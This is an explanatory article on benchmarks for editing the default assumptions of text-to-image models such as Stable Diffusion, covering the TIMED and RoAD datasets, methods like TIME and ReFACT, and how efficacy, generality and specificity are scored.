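# Testing edits to text-to-image models: benchmarks of source and destination prompts and what they measure

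## Editing what an image model assumes

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. A prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, and the model fills in the rest with whatever was common in its training data. Given "a pack of roses", it usually produces red roses, although the prompt mentions no colour. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) calls such a default an implicit assumption and shows how to replace it inside the model, so that the same prompt produces blue roses.

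Model editing changes one association in a trained model without retraining the whole model. Two prompts specify the edit. The source prompt ("a pack of roses") leaves an attribute unstated, and the edit changes what the model assumes by default. The destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses") is the same prompt with the wanted attribute stated. A benchmark for model editing is a collection of such pairs, each with further prompts for checking how far the change reaches.

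Many defaults are worth keeping because they save users from having to specify details, such as a blue sky in a landscape. Others cause trouble for the model's provider because they go out of date or repeat stereotypes. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edited "The President of the United States" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, a change that a provider would since have had to reverse. When Orgad and colleagues generated images for "A photo of a CEO", only 4% showed women. A provider may also want a deliberately false default, such as blue roses in a game's fictional world.

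Users can get blue roses by typing "blue roses", but only if they think to specify the color, and someone who types "a CEO" may get a man without asking for one. Retraining the model on better data would change the default for everyone, but it would be very expensive. Lighter retraining, called fine-tuning, can make the model lose abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The edit that turns roses blue takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. It is fast because the model can already draw blue roses, so the edit only has to make the prompt "roses" produce them.

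Image models released since 2023 still draw what a prompt states more reliably than what it only implies. *EruDiff* (2026) reports that diffusion models render explicit prompts with high fidelity but fail on implicit ones that require scientific or cultural background knowledge. Its method for narrowing this gap improved two leading models, FLUX and Qwen-Image.

### From prompt to picture

Most published tests of model editing used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model with two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a diffusion model turns those numbers into an image.

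The encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a stored embedding, which is a vector of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The encoder then passes these vectors through a series of layers, which update each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector for "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" therefore includes some information from "blue", which makes it different from the vector for "roses" in "a pack of roses". Several editing methods rely on this difference.

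A diffusion model starts from random noise and, over many steps, estimates the noise and removes some of it until a picture remains. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, write the model as a function *f*(*x*, *p*) of the starting noise *x* and the prompt *p*. With a deterministic denoising procedure, the same noise and prompt always give the same picture, and changing the seed changes the picture. A default is a tendency over many seeds, so a test of an edit has to count results across many images. Fixing the seed also lets a researcher compare pictures from before and after an edit, knowing that only the edit caused any difference.

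Text and image meet in the cross-attention layers, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 has sixteen. In each layer, two matrices convert every token's vector *c* into a key, *W*ₖ*c*, and a value, *W*ᵥ*c*. Each region of the unfinished image supplies a query. The layer compares the queries *Q* with all the keys *K* and returns a weighted average of the values *V*:

output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*m*) *V*

Here *m* is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. A region whose query matches the key for "roses" receives mostly the value for "roses", so it takes on the visual content that value carries. The two matrices act only on the text. Orgad and colleagues chose to edit them because they do the same thing at every denoising step and for every seed.

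Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder that produce vectors in the same space. Training raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own caption and lowered it for mismatched pairs. The text encoder processes words from left to right, so the vector for a whole text is taken from the end marker, the only position that can gather information from every word.

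CLIP has two uses in this field. Its text encoder produces the vectors that guide Stable Diffusion's image generation, and most benchmarks use the complete model as an automatic classifier. For example, it compares a generated image with "a dog" and "a green dog" and labels the image with the closer text.

### Editing a model, editing a picture

In much of what people call image editing, a user supplies a picture and an instruction for altering it. *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (2026) presents TIEdit, a benchmark of this task with 512 source images and eight types of edit. Ten editing systems produced 5,120 results, all of which a person can inspect. Recolouring the roses in one photograph does not change the system, so the next request for roses will produce red ones again. An edit to the model, however, changes every later picture that depends on the altered association, including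 pictures for prompts that nobody has thought to try. No one can inspect all of those, so a benchmark has to sample prompts, and a poor sample makes its results unreliable.

Personalization teaches a model a new person or object, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. Gu and colleagues distinguish it from editing by what should happen to the old association. A personalized model should still produce an ordinary dog when prompted with "a dog", but a model edited to make dogs green should not, because the edit is meant to remove the old association entirely.

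### Where the methods intervene

The main methods make their edits at different stages between prompt and image, and the stage largely explains what each method can and cannot alter.

Memory-based Prompt Editing (MPE), which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the prompt before it enters the model. It keeps a list of edits and checks each prompt for any wording of an edited phrase. If it finds one, it substitutes the new text, so "The U.S. president reading a book" becomes "Joe Biden reading a book". Because the model stays unchanged, MPE is not model editing in the strict sense, but it attempts the same task and is a useful comparison.

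EmbEdit, from He, Zhang and Zhao's *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024), changes a single word's embedding. To turn bears into polar bears, it adjusts the 768 numbers stored for "bear" until the text encoder's output for the word approaches its output for "polar bear". A prompt without the edited word gives exactly the same picture as before, which also means that an edit to "dog" cannot affect "a puppy".

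ReFACT, from 2023, edits one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer in the text encoder. An MLP processes each token's vector separately. Arad and colleagues treat this one as a store in which a key for "The President of the United States" retrieves a value. They compute a new value that brings the encoder's output for the phrase close to its output for "Joe Biden", then write it into the layer. This changes 0.24% of the model's parameters.

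*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMCID, which extends the idea to several MLP layers of the text encoder and to as many as 1,000 concepts. EMCID fits a new value for each concept separately, then inserts all the values together. The fitting also uses the diffusion model, whose noise estimates for the source prompt have to match its estimates for the destination prompt.

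TIME, the method of Orgad and colleagues, leaves the text encoder unchanged and replaces the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, which hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. It chooses new matrices whose outputs for "roses" in the source prompt are close to the old matrices' outputs for "roses" in the destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses", and it penalizes differences between the new and old matrices. The model then applies the new matrices to every other word in later prompts too.

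Unified Concept Editing (UCE) also changes these matrices, but for many concepts at once. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced TIME's general penalty with an explicit list of concepts whose keys and values should not change. They used the method to erase artists' styles, balance the gender and race of people shown in various professions, and redirect one concept to another. Of the methods from 2023, it has stayed in use the longest. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline, on the grounds that it needs no retraining and suits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on its formula to erase concepts with an update that leaves many matrix entries at zero.

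### Three criteria from language models

Researchers judge all these edits by standards that come from work on text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. Their method, ROME, rewrites one MLP layer in the middle of a language model so that the model associates the subject with a different object, such as Paris. ReFACT adapts this method.

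CounterFact, a dataset built to test ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert into the model. The statements were chosen because the model gave them a low probability, whereas earlier benchmarks had often used changes that the model already treated as fairly likely. Each record also includes paraphrases of the statement and prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still correct.

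Testing on neighbouring subjects addresses a defect in an older test, which measured side effects on a randomly chosen unrelated fact. On the model GPT-2 XL, every editing method scored between 23% and 25% on it, about the same as the unedited model, because a random fact is too unrelated to the edited one to be affected. Testing on neighbours showed differences between the methods. Plain fine-tuning inserted the new fact in 100% of cases but reduced the share of neighbours with the right answer from 78.1% to 40.4%. ROME also inserted the fact in 100% of cases, carried the change to 96.4% of paraphrases and kept the right answer for 75.4% of neighbours.

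Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) scaled the approach to thousands of simultaneous edits in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. They illustrate the criteria with an edit that makes the basketball player Michael Jordan a baseball player. Orgad and colleagues applied the same criteria to images in TIMED, the dataset published with TIME. One of its edits turns dogs green.

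| Criterion | Language model: Michael Jordan now plays baseball | Image model: "a dog" becomes "a green dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The sentence used for the edit ends in "baseball" | "A dog" gives a green dog |
| Generality | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" also gets "baseball" | "A puppy" gives a green puppy |
| Specificity | Kobe Bryant still plays basketball | "A cat" gives a cat of ordinary colour |

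In image benchmarks, positive prompts, such as "a puppy", are related prompts that the edit should also affect, and negative prompts, such as "a cat", are nearby ones that it should leave unchanged. (In image generators, "negative prompt" has a different meaning: a list of things to keep out of a picture.) Efficacy is the percentage of images from the source prompt that show the edit. Generality is the same percentage for positive prompts. Specificity is the percentage of images from negative prompts that don't show the edit.

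CounterFact's scoring method does not carry over to image models. A language model assigns probabilities to "Paris" and "Seattle", so CounterFact tests whether an edit worked by comparing these probabilities in the edited model. A diffusion model does not assign a probability to "green", so a person or a program has to classify the image, and classification errors affect every score.

### What later tests of language models found

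Research on editing language models is older and more extensive than research on editing image models, and its later results are a reason to be cautious about high scores on these three criteria.

Changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these consequences ripple effects and tested for them with 5,000 edits. The editing methods usually changed the target fact but often missed its consequences. A simple alternative worked best: putting the new fact into the prompt without changing the weights, much as MPE does for images. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) also found a gap of up to 24% between edited facts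 and facts that follow from them. They used small GPT-2 models that scored poorly even on the edited facts, so the gap may be a different size in larger models.

Paraphrases are also a problem, despite ROME's 96.4%. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, say that edits to conventional language models show up when a prompt nearly copies the original wording, but not reliably when the question is rephrased or reversed. They had more success with diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order. They raised correct answers to reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% on one such model, LLaDA-8B, by fitting each edit to several partly masked versions of the same statement. How much an edit spreads evidently depends on the architecture and the range of wordings used to make the edit, and both can improve.

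*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests had greatly overstated efficacy. It used six editing methods to correct questions that the model Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, then let the edited model answer freely. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Harder questions explain little of the drop. With the same edits on CounterFact, the average over three models fell from 96.5% to 55.7% when only the testing method changed. The main cause was teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word and has it predict only the next word, so an early mistake doesn't affect the rest. Earlier tests also hid errors by cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer. Under realistic testing, the success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 consecutive edits.

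*CRANE* (2026) describes an edit to a model that reasons in text about pictures. The edit assigned a photograph of the central library of UNAM, the national university in Mexico City, to Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit looked almost perfect under teacher forcing, but when the model generated freely, its reasoning identified the building as UNAM's and rejected the edit.

Teacher forcing does not affect image benchmarks, because the model has to produce the whole picture unaided. But Yang and colleagues also criticize testing an edit on the same prompt that defined it, which image benchmarks do. TIMED measures efficacy this way, and a high efficacy score is the least an edit should achieve.

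The three criteria miss some kinds of damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested how language models weigh a supplied document against stored knowledge on unedited facts over 1,000 successive edits. In the clearest case, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was identical to the unedited model's, but its errors in judging when to trust a document had grown twentyfold relative to a random change of matched size. Tests of the edited fact, its paraphrases and its neighbours check only answers, so they could not detect this change.

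Newer unified models, which generate both text and images from a single network, bring the two lines of research together. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied language-model editors, including MEMIT, to three such models and then requested images with prompts that did not reveal the edited attribute. For example, they tested whether a model edited to believe that apples are blue would draw a blue apple. The edits succeeded in text up to about 92% of the time, but the best overall rate of correct images was 18.5%. Having the model write out the edited fact before generating the image raised the rate by as much as 18.6 percentage points, which suggests that the edit was present in the network but too weak to determine the image. The study did not test TIME or ReFACT, which were designed for models with a separate text encoder and cross-attention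 layers. Its results show that an edit's success in text is poor evidence of its success in images, so an image benchmark has to examine the images.

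## How a benchmark entry is written and filtered

The pictures that a benchmark examines depend on the prompts its writers chose. TIMED has 147 test entries, each describing one edit. Orgad and colleagues print the entry for green dogs in full:

| Use | Source version | Destination version |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A dog | A green dog |
| Positive | A puppy | A green puppy |
| Positive | An angry dog | A green angry dog |
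| Positive | A bulldog | A green bulldog |
| Positive | A chihuahua | A green chihuahua |
| Positive | A pixel art of a dog | A pixel art of a green dog |
| Negative | A cat | A green cat |
| Negative | A bunny | A green bunny |
| Negative | A hyena | A green hyena |
| Negative | A fox | A green fox |
| Negative | A wolf | A green wolf |

The editing method receives only the first row. The edited model then generates 24 images for each of the eleven prompts in the middle column, 264 in all, and CLIP compares each image with the two texts in its row. The destination versions of the ten test prompts are used only for scoring.

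### Choosing the prompts

A source prompt needs a default that the model follows fairly consistently. If a model already drew green dogs half the time, a green dog after the edit would be weak evidence that the edit had worked. The destination prompt should change one attribute, and the change has to be visible. TIMED's entries cover more than colour, including square pizzas, wooden pedestals, a female Harry Potter and sushi at McDonald's. Some entries are hard to judge, such as one that changes "subway" to "subway pizza". He and colleagues, who proposed EmbEdit, point out that "subway" can mean a railway or a food chain, and that a picture of a pizza does not show whose pizza it is.

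The right positive prompts depend on the attribute. A bulldog can be green, so "a bulldog" is a fair test of the edit in the table, but it would be useless for testing an edit from "dog" to "schnauzer dog", because a bulldog cannot be a schnauzer.

The five positives for green dogs also differ in difficulty. "An angry dog" and "a pixel art of a dog" repeat the edited word, so a method can get them right by attaching "green" to the word "dog". The other three do not contain the word, so the change has to reach related words too. He and colleagues reject "a puppy" as a positive for "dog" because they consider the two words different in meaning. All five positives in their sample entry, which turns bears into polar bears, contain "bear". This choice favours EmbEdit, which cannot affect a prompt without the edited word. But a provider who wants green dogs in a game would consider a brown puppy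 a failure.

Negative prompts have to be close enough to the subject that a clumsy edit would change them. If the subject is a dog, wolves, foxes and hyenas are close because they look like dogs, and cats and rabbits because they are also common pets. Writers can disagree about which neighbours an edit should leave alone, and some of TIMED's negatives are open to dispute. Adding the attribute to every neighbour can also produce strange comparison texts. For example, the entry for polar bears pairs "a sloth" with "a polar sloth", and it is unclear what a picture of a polar sloth would show.

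Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, set explicit rules for new test prompts for 24 TIMED edits. For each edit, the language model Gemini wrote four positives, which put the subject in a new scene or style, and eight negatives about things that resemble the subject or often appear with it. A second model, Claude Opus, checked every pair. A positive had to show the subject, and its destination version could change only the attribute. A negative could not be about the subject or a kind of it.

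The team had these prompts written only after finalizing all the edits, and discarded any that matched a text used to make the edits. This filter matters for TIME, which fits each edit to "a dog" and also to "a photo of a dog", "an image of a dog" and "a picture of a dog". Testing on those phrases would show little about how far the edit spreads.

### The oracle filter

An edit made from text alone cannot teach a model to draw something new, so if the unedited model cannot draw green dogs, even a perfect edit will fail. Orgad and colleagues therefore first checked what the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw when given the destination prompts directly, a set-up they call the oracle.

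The model drew 24 images for each of an entry's five positive destination prompts, and CLIP labelled each image as the source or the destination version. The entry's score *A* is the share of its 120 images that CLIP labelled as the destination:

*A* = (1/120) Σⱼ Σᵢ [ sim(*f*(*xᵢ*, *dⱼ*), *dⱼ*) > sim(*f*(*xᵢ*, *dⱼ*), *sⱼ*) ]

Here *f* is the unedited model, *xᵢ* is the starting noise for seed *i*, and *sⱼ* and *dⱼ* are the source and destination versions of positive prompt *j*. The function sim is CLIP's similarity score, and the square bracket equals one when the inequality holds and zero otherwise. Orgad and colleagues dropped the 43 entries that scored below 0.8, which means fewer than 96 correct images, and kept the other 104.

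They also found a correlation of 0.73 between the oracle's performance and TIME's success, so differences in the oracle's performance account for about half of the variation in TIME's results (0.73² ≈ 0.53). This supports the reasoning behind the filter, since a poor result often reflects the limits of the image model rather than a fault in the editing method. However, some of the correlation may come from CLIP. If CLIP recognizes an attribute poorly, it will give low scores to good pictures from both the oracle and the edited model.

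The filter checks only the positive prompts, so an entry can pass even if its negative prompts confuse the classifier or its source prompt has a weak default. On the 104 entries, CLIP classified 9.9% of the unedited model's pictures from negative prompts, and 10.5% of those from source prompts, as showing the edit.

Some of the 104 entries also share a source prompt, which makes the set less varied. "Subway", for example, appears once with pizza and once with sushi. To make many edits in one model, Orgad and colleagues removed entries with the same source text, which left 82.

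Orgad and colleagues used eight separate entries to choose TIME's settings. They compared 32 versions of the method, which differed in the strength of the penalty on changes, in the matrices edited and in whether the edit used extra phrasings such as "a photo of a dog". They chose the version with the highest harmonic mean of generality and specificity, an average that falls sharply if either value is low. The best version scored 66.58% and the runner-up 66.26%. Eight entries are too few to distinguish between versions with such close scores, so the published settings are one reasonable choice among several.

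### What the filter costs

The filter removed 29% of the entries, and the correlation of 0.73 suggests that TIME would have done worse than average on them. Scores on the remaining 104 therefore measure performance on easier edits than the writers originally proposed.

The filter also raises the oracle's score, which Orgad and colleagues treat as an upper bound for methods that edit from text. The oracle's generality is 94.7% on the 104 entries they kept, but they kept those entries because the oracle scored well on this same measure. It scored below 80% on each dropped entry, so if they used the same version of CLIP for filtering and scoring, the oracle's average over all 147 entries was at most about 90%.

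The choice of entries can also change how methods compare. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested a new method, in which a language model writes and then revises a program that makes the edit, on 16 edits of their own and 24 drawn at random from TIMED's 104. They scored the pictures with a vision-language judge, a model that answers questions about images. The new method beat TIME by 25.5 percentage points on their own edits and by 3.1 points, well within the margin of error, on the TIMED edits. The team had developed the method on the first set, which probably inflated its lead there. But TIME's own success rate also differed, from 41.1% of images in the first set to 71.2% in the second, and the new method's development does not explain that. The filter may be part of the reason, though the two sets differ in other ways too.

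Using CLIP for both filtering and scoring also hides CLIP's errors from the final scores. If CLIP wrongly accepts pictures for an entry, the filter keeps the entry and the scoring repeats the mistake. The filter also removes entries whose good pictures CLIP wrongly rejects, so those entries are never scored.

An entry can evidently pass the filter even when the model often fails to draw what the destination prompt describes. For the same 24 edits, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images from the destination prompts, as in the filter, and the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, checked whether each image contained the subject and matched the description. The images passed both checks 78.8% of the time for the edited prompt and 57.1% of the time for the positives. CLIP's figures for the full 104 entries are 98.1% and 94.7%. The judge's test is stricter, because CLIP only measures which of two texts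 is closer to the image, and a patch of green with no dog in it can be closer to "a green dog" than to "a dog".

Whether an entry passes the filter also depends on the wording of its positives. Gao, Xu and colleagues' new prompts describe fuller scenes, such as a watch on a velvet pillow inside a display case. The unedited model passed both of the judge's questions only 40.4% of the time when given the destination versions. CLIP accepted 79.6% of the pictures on average, just under the filter's threshold of 80%. A filter based on these scenes would have dropped some of the entries that TIMED keeps.

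### RoAD: new people in old roles

Most of TIMED's edits change only one attribute of a thing. A provider may also need larger edits, such as replacing the holder of a public office. Arad and colleagues wrote the Roles and Appearances Dataset (RoAD) to test ReFACT on these larger edits. It has 100 entries, 90 for testing and 10 for tuning. Role entries change who fills a role, and appearance entries make one thing look like another, such as an apple like an avocado.

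Each RoAD entry has five positives and five negatives, as in TIMED, but the edit has three parts: an edit prompt, a source and a target. In TIMED, the source prompt is the wording whose default the edit changes. RoAD calls this wording the edit prompt and uses "source" for the old answer.

| | TIMED | RoAD, role | RoAD, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording whose default changes | "A dog" (source) | "The Prince of Wales" (edit prompt) | "A computer" (edit prompt) |
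| Old answer | Not recorded | "Prince Charles" (source) | "A computer" (source) |
| New answer | "A green dog" (destination) | "Prince William" (target) | "A laptop" (target) |
| A negative prompt | "A wolf" | "Prince Harry" | "A computer screen" |
| Text that its picture should not match | "A green wolf" | "Prince William" | "A laptop screen" |

Four of the positives for the Prince of Wales place him in a scene, such as a park or a carriage. The fifth describes him as heir apparent to the British throne instead of using the title. The negatives are Prince Harry, the Queen, the Duke of Edinburgh, the Duchess of Cambridge and Prince Charles. Including Charles tests whether the model can still draw him by name after he loses the title. Appearance entries cannot include such a test, because the edited thing and its old look have the same name.

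Arad and colleagues count 46 role entries and 64 appearance entries, but the dataset has only 100 entries. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 41 roles and 49 appearances for the test set in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, so the correct number of appearance entries is probably 54.

TIME could not run on RoAD as it stood, because TIME pairs each word of the source prompt with the same word in the destination prompt, and RoAD does not require the two to share any words. TIME can pair most of the words in "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", but "apple" and "avocado" give it nothing to pair. For roles, Arad and colleagues lengthened the target to phrases such as "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". This phrase contains the whole edit prompt, and the vectors for the shared words include information from "Joe Biden", which comes before them. They found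 no natural phrase like this for appearances, so they let TIME edit only the padding, the filler tokens that bring every prompt up to a fixed length. Padding comes after the words, so its vectors also carry some information about them.

The adapted TIME did badly on RoAD, where its efficacy was 52.2%, compared with 93.4% for ReFACT. In the same study, TIME reached 83.2% on TIMED and ReFACT 98.2%. Some of TIME's images were incoherent, and its FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 17.56, up from 12.67 for the unedited model.

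Arad and colleagues tried two other adaptations on the tuning entries. Generality fell from 42% to 31% with one and to 17% with the other, and they concluded that TIME's weakness comes from the part of the model it edits. Ten entries and two alternatives are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. The same team designed both RoAD and ReFACT, and more than half of the test entries require a kind of change that TIME has no proper way to express. The comparison shows that ReFACT can handle a wider range of edits, but the TIMED results are a fairer guide to which method is better at the edits TIME was built for.

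Arad and colleagues collected the RoAD entries by hand and describe no numerical filter. They chose roles and objects that a text-to-image model draws consistently, which also selects for easy entries, though less visibly than a numerical filter would. With the same classifier, the oracle's generality is 96.7% on RoAD and 93.3% on TIMED. The tuning entries were so easy that ReFACT reached 100% efficacy on them at ten of the eleven layers they tried.

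A role entry goes out of date as models change because it records the old answer. One entry replaces Shinzo Abe with Fumio Kishida as prime minister of Japan. A model trained on more recent pictures may already draw Kishida, so the edit would change nothing. Kishida left office in 2024.

### Running the entries on newer models

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that each image model would fail on different entries. The default test file in their code, TIMED_test_set_filtered_SD14.csv, has the model used for filtering in its name. They also published the unfiltered 147 entries, so anyone with a newer model can repeat the filtering, which would require generating 17,640 images.

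The published tests on newer models do not report filtering the entries again. In the 2024 paper that introduced EmbEdit, He and colleagues ran the same 104 entries on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor of version 1.4. The old filter seems to have done little harm on average, since the oracle's generality was 94.7% on version 1.4 and 95.2% on XL, but XL may still draw some individual entries badly. The test also left out the 43 entries that version 1.4 had failed, some of which XL may be able to draw. TIME's settings transferred much less well than the entries. Editing failed completely on XL with the penalty that Orgad and colleagues had chosen for version 1.4, so He and colleagues had to search for a new value.

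In 2025, He, Liu and colleagues tested whether edits survive later fine-tuning, using RoAD's 90 test entries on both versions. They tuned ReFACT by hand for XL but do not describe reselecting the entries. They also worked with FLUX, a newer model, but only to remove unsafe content, with a different set of prompts. The TIMED experiments of Gao, Xu and colleagues, from November 2026, still use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

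FLUX is a diffusion transformer, a design built entirely from attention layers that has replaced the older U-Net in many leading image models. No published run of TIMED or RoAD on a diffusion transformer has turned up. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of them, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, with a new dataset, LOCK, which also pairs prompts such as "the Batman walking through a desert" and "a character walking through a desert". The second prompt removes a piece of knowledge instead of stating a new default. The team used the first prompt to find the blocks of the network where the words "the Batman" contribute most to the image. They then fed the second prompt to those blocks only, to check whether Batman disappeared. LOCK therefore helps researchers decide where to edit a diffusion transformer, but it doesn't test whether a default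 has changed, as TIMED does.

The design of these models also affects which methods a benchmark can include. PixArt-α brings in the prompt through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion does. FLUX processes the prompt in a separate branch that exchanges information with the image in every shared attention layer. The text vectors that a layer receives in FLUX can therefore vary with the image, whereas TIME relies on text vectors that stay the same for every seed and denoising step.

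Filtering TIMED again for FLUX will probably produce a different list from the 104, and scores on different lists are not comparable. The entries that FLUX can draw are enough for comparing editing methods on FLUX. A fair comparison of FLUX with Stable Diffusion needs entries that both models can draw, and should also report each model's oracle score.

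## Turning images into scores

Orgad and colleagues test each TIMED entry on a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that edits can't interfere with each other. The 104 entries therefore require 104 edited models and, at 264 images per entry, 27,456 images.

The image model uses its default settings of 50 denoising steps and 512 × 512 pixel images. The classifier is ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. Orgad and colleagues count its labels, including the wrong ones, and average the counts over prompts and entries.

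### From images to percentages

Let *g* be the edited model and *xᵢ* the starting noise for seed *i*. The edit has a source prompt *s*₀ ("a dog") and a destination prompt *d*₀ ("a green dog"). Each positive prompt *j* has a plain version *sⱼ* and a destination version *dⱼ*, and each negative prompt *k* has a plain version *nₖ* ("a cat") and a version with the attribute added, *aₖ* ("a green cat"). The function sim and the square brackets mean the same as in the formula for the oracle filter. The scores for one entry are:

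efficacy = (1/24) Σᵢ [ sim(*g*(*xᵢ*, *s*₀), *d*₀) > sim(*g*(*xᵢ*, *s*₀), *s*₀) ]

generality = (1/120) Σⱼ Σᵢ [ sim(*g*(*xᵢ*, *sⱼ*), *dⱼ*) > sim(*g*(*xᵢ*, *sⱼ*), *sⱼ*) ]

specificity = (1/120) Σₖ Σᵢ [ sim(*g*(*xᵢ*, *nₖ*), *nₖ*) > sim(*g*(*xᵢ*, *nₖ*), *aₖ*) ]

The edited model always receives the plain version of a prompt. The inequality for specificity is reversed because an image of a cat should stay closer to "a cat" than to "a green cat".

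RoAD scores roles slightly differently. Arad and colleagues generate a picture from "The Prince of Wales in the park" and use CLIP to choose between "Prince Charles in the park" and "Prince William in the park", neither of which is the prompt that produced the picture.

Here is the green-dog entry worked through with invented counts:

| Prompt | Images with the desired label, out of 24 (invented) |
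|---|---|
| A dog | 22 green |
| A puppy | 15 green |
| An angry dog | 22 green |
| A bulldog | 17 green |
| A chihuahua | 12 green |
| A pixel art of a dog | 21 green |
| A cat | 20 ordinary |
| A bunny | 22 ordinary |
| A hyena | 14 ordinary |
| A fox | 16 ordinary |
| A wolf | 9 ordinary |

Efficacy is 22/24, or 91.7%. The positive prompts produced 87 green images out of 120, a generality of 72.5%, and the negative prompts produced 81 ordinary images out of 120, a specificity of 67.5%. The benchmark's published figures are averages of such percentages over all 104 entries.

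These scores leave out a lot of information. In the invented entry, most wolves have turned green, but the specificity would still be 67.5% if the unwanted changes were spread evenly across all five animals. The brackets also leave out the margin, so a picture only just closer to "a green puppy" counts as much as a vividly green one.

### Baseline and oracle

A generality score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model behaves before the edit, so Orgad and colleagues score the unedited model in two ways. For the baseline, they give it the source prompts to measure how often CLIP finds the new attribute without an edit. For the oracle, they use the same set-up as in the filter, with the destination prompts for efficacy and generality and the plain prompts for the negatives.

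These are TIME's results from 2023 on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| | Baseline | TIME | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.50% | 88.10% | 98.08% |
| Generality | 12.33% | 69.04% | 94.72% |
| Specificity | 90.13% | 68.34% | 90.13% |

For efficacy and generality, a useful reading is the share of the distance from baseline to oracle that the edit covers:

share = (score − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

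The generality score covers (69.04 − 12.33) / (94.72 − 12.33) = 56.71 / 82.39, or about 69%, of the range from the baseline to the oracle. For efficacy, the share is 77.60 / 87.58, or about 89%. Both shares are close to the raw scores only because two effects nearly cancel. Subtracting the baseline from the score lowers the result, and dividing by a range smaller than 100 points raises it.

The formula does not work for specificity. For negative prompts, the baseline and the oracle are the same model with the same prompts, so they have the same score and the formula would divide by zero. Specificity is instead judged by how far the edit lowers the score. TIME lowers it from 90.13% to 68.34%, a loss of 21.79 points. CLIP found the unwanted attribute in about 1,230 of 12,480 pictures before the edits and in about 3,950 afterwards, so the edits account for only the increase.

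The 22 points are a net figure. An edit can also move a few pictures from the wrong label to the right one, which offsets some of the new errors. A researcher who used the same seeds before and after the edit could count the changes in each direction, but the benchmark reports only the totals.

The oracle is a reference point for methods that edit from text, and a method can score higher than the oracle. In tests by Arad and colleagues, ReFACT had an efficacy of 98.19% on TIMED, compared with 97.04% for the oracle. The difference is small enough to be chance, but nothing in the procedure prevents an edited model from drawing an attribute more reliably than the original model does when the prompt states it.

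Baseline and oracle are most valuable when two studies score the same method differently. Arad and colleagues tested TIME again on TIMED, using 25 seeds and a much larger version of CLIP, ViT-G/14. TIME's generality fell from 69.04% to 64.08%, and its specificity rose from 68.34% to 75.95%. On these figures alone, TIME seems to have become a more cautious method. But the unedited model's scores moved in the same direction. Its specificity rose from 90.13% to 95.68%, and its score on the positive prompts fell from 12.33% to 6.21%. The larger classifier evidently finds the new attribute less often in any set of pictures. Measured against the unedited model, the two studies nearly agree:

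| TIME on TIMED | With ViT-B/32 | With ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance covered, efficacy | 89% | 85% |
| Share of the distance covered, generality | 69% | 66% |
| Loss of specificity | 21.8 points | 19.7 points |

A specificity gap of 7.6 points shrinks to 2.1 points, so any comparison of raw scores across papers should start with the baselines and oracles.

### What the ± figures cover

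Orgad and colleagues report every score with its standard deviation across seeds, for example 69.04% ± 2.15 for TIME's generality. The model generates one image per prompt with each seed, so the 520 positive prompts give one generality score per seed. The 24 scores typically differ from their average by about two points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce with 520 images.

The published score is the average of all 24, so most of this variation cancels out. The choice of seeds leaves an uncertainty of about 2.15 / √24, or 0.4 points. The ± figure is therefore about five times too large as a measure of the seeds' effect on the published score.

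It leaves out a bigger source of uncertainty, the small number of edits behind the score. Some edits spread to nearly every positive prompt and others hardly spread at all, so a different set of 104 edits would have given a different average. Generating more images for the same edits would not show how different.

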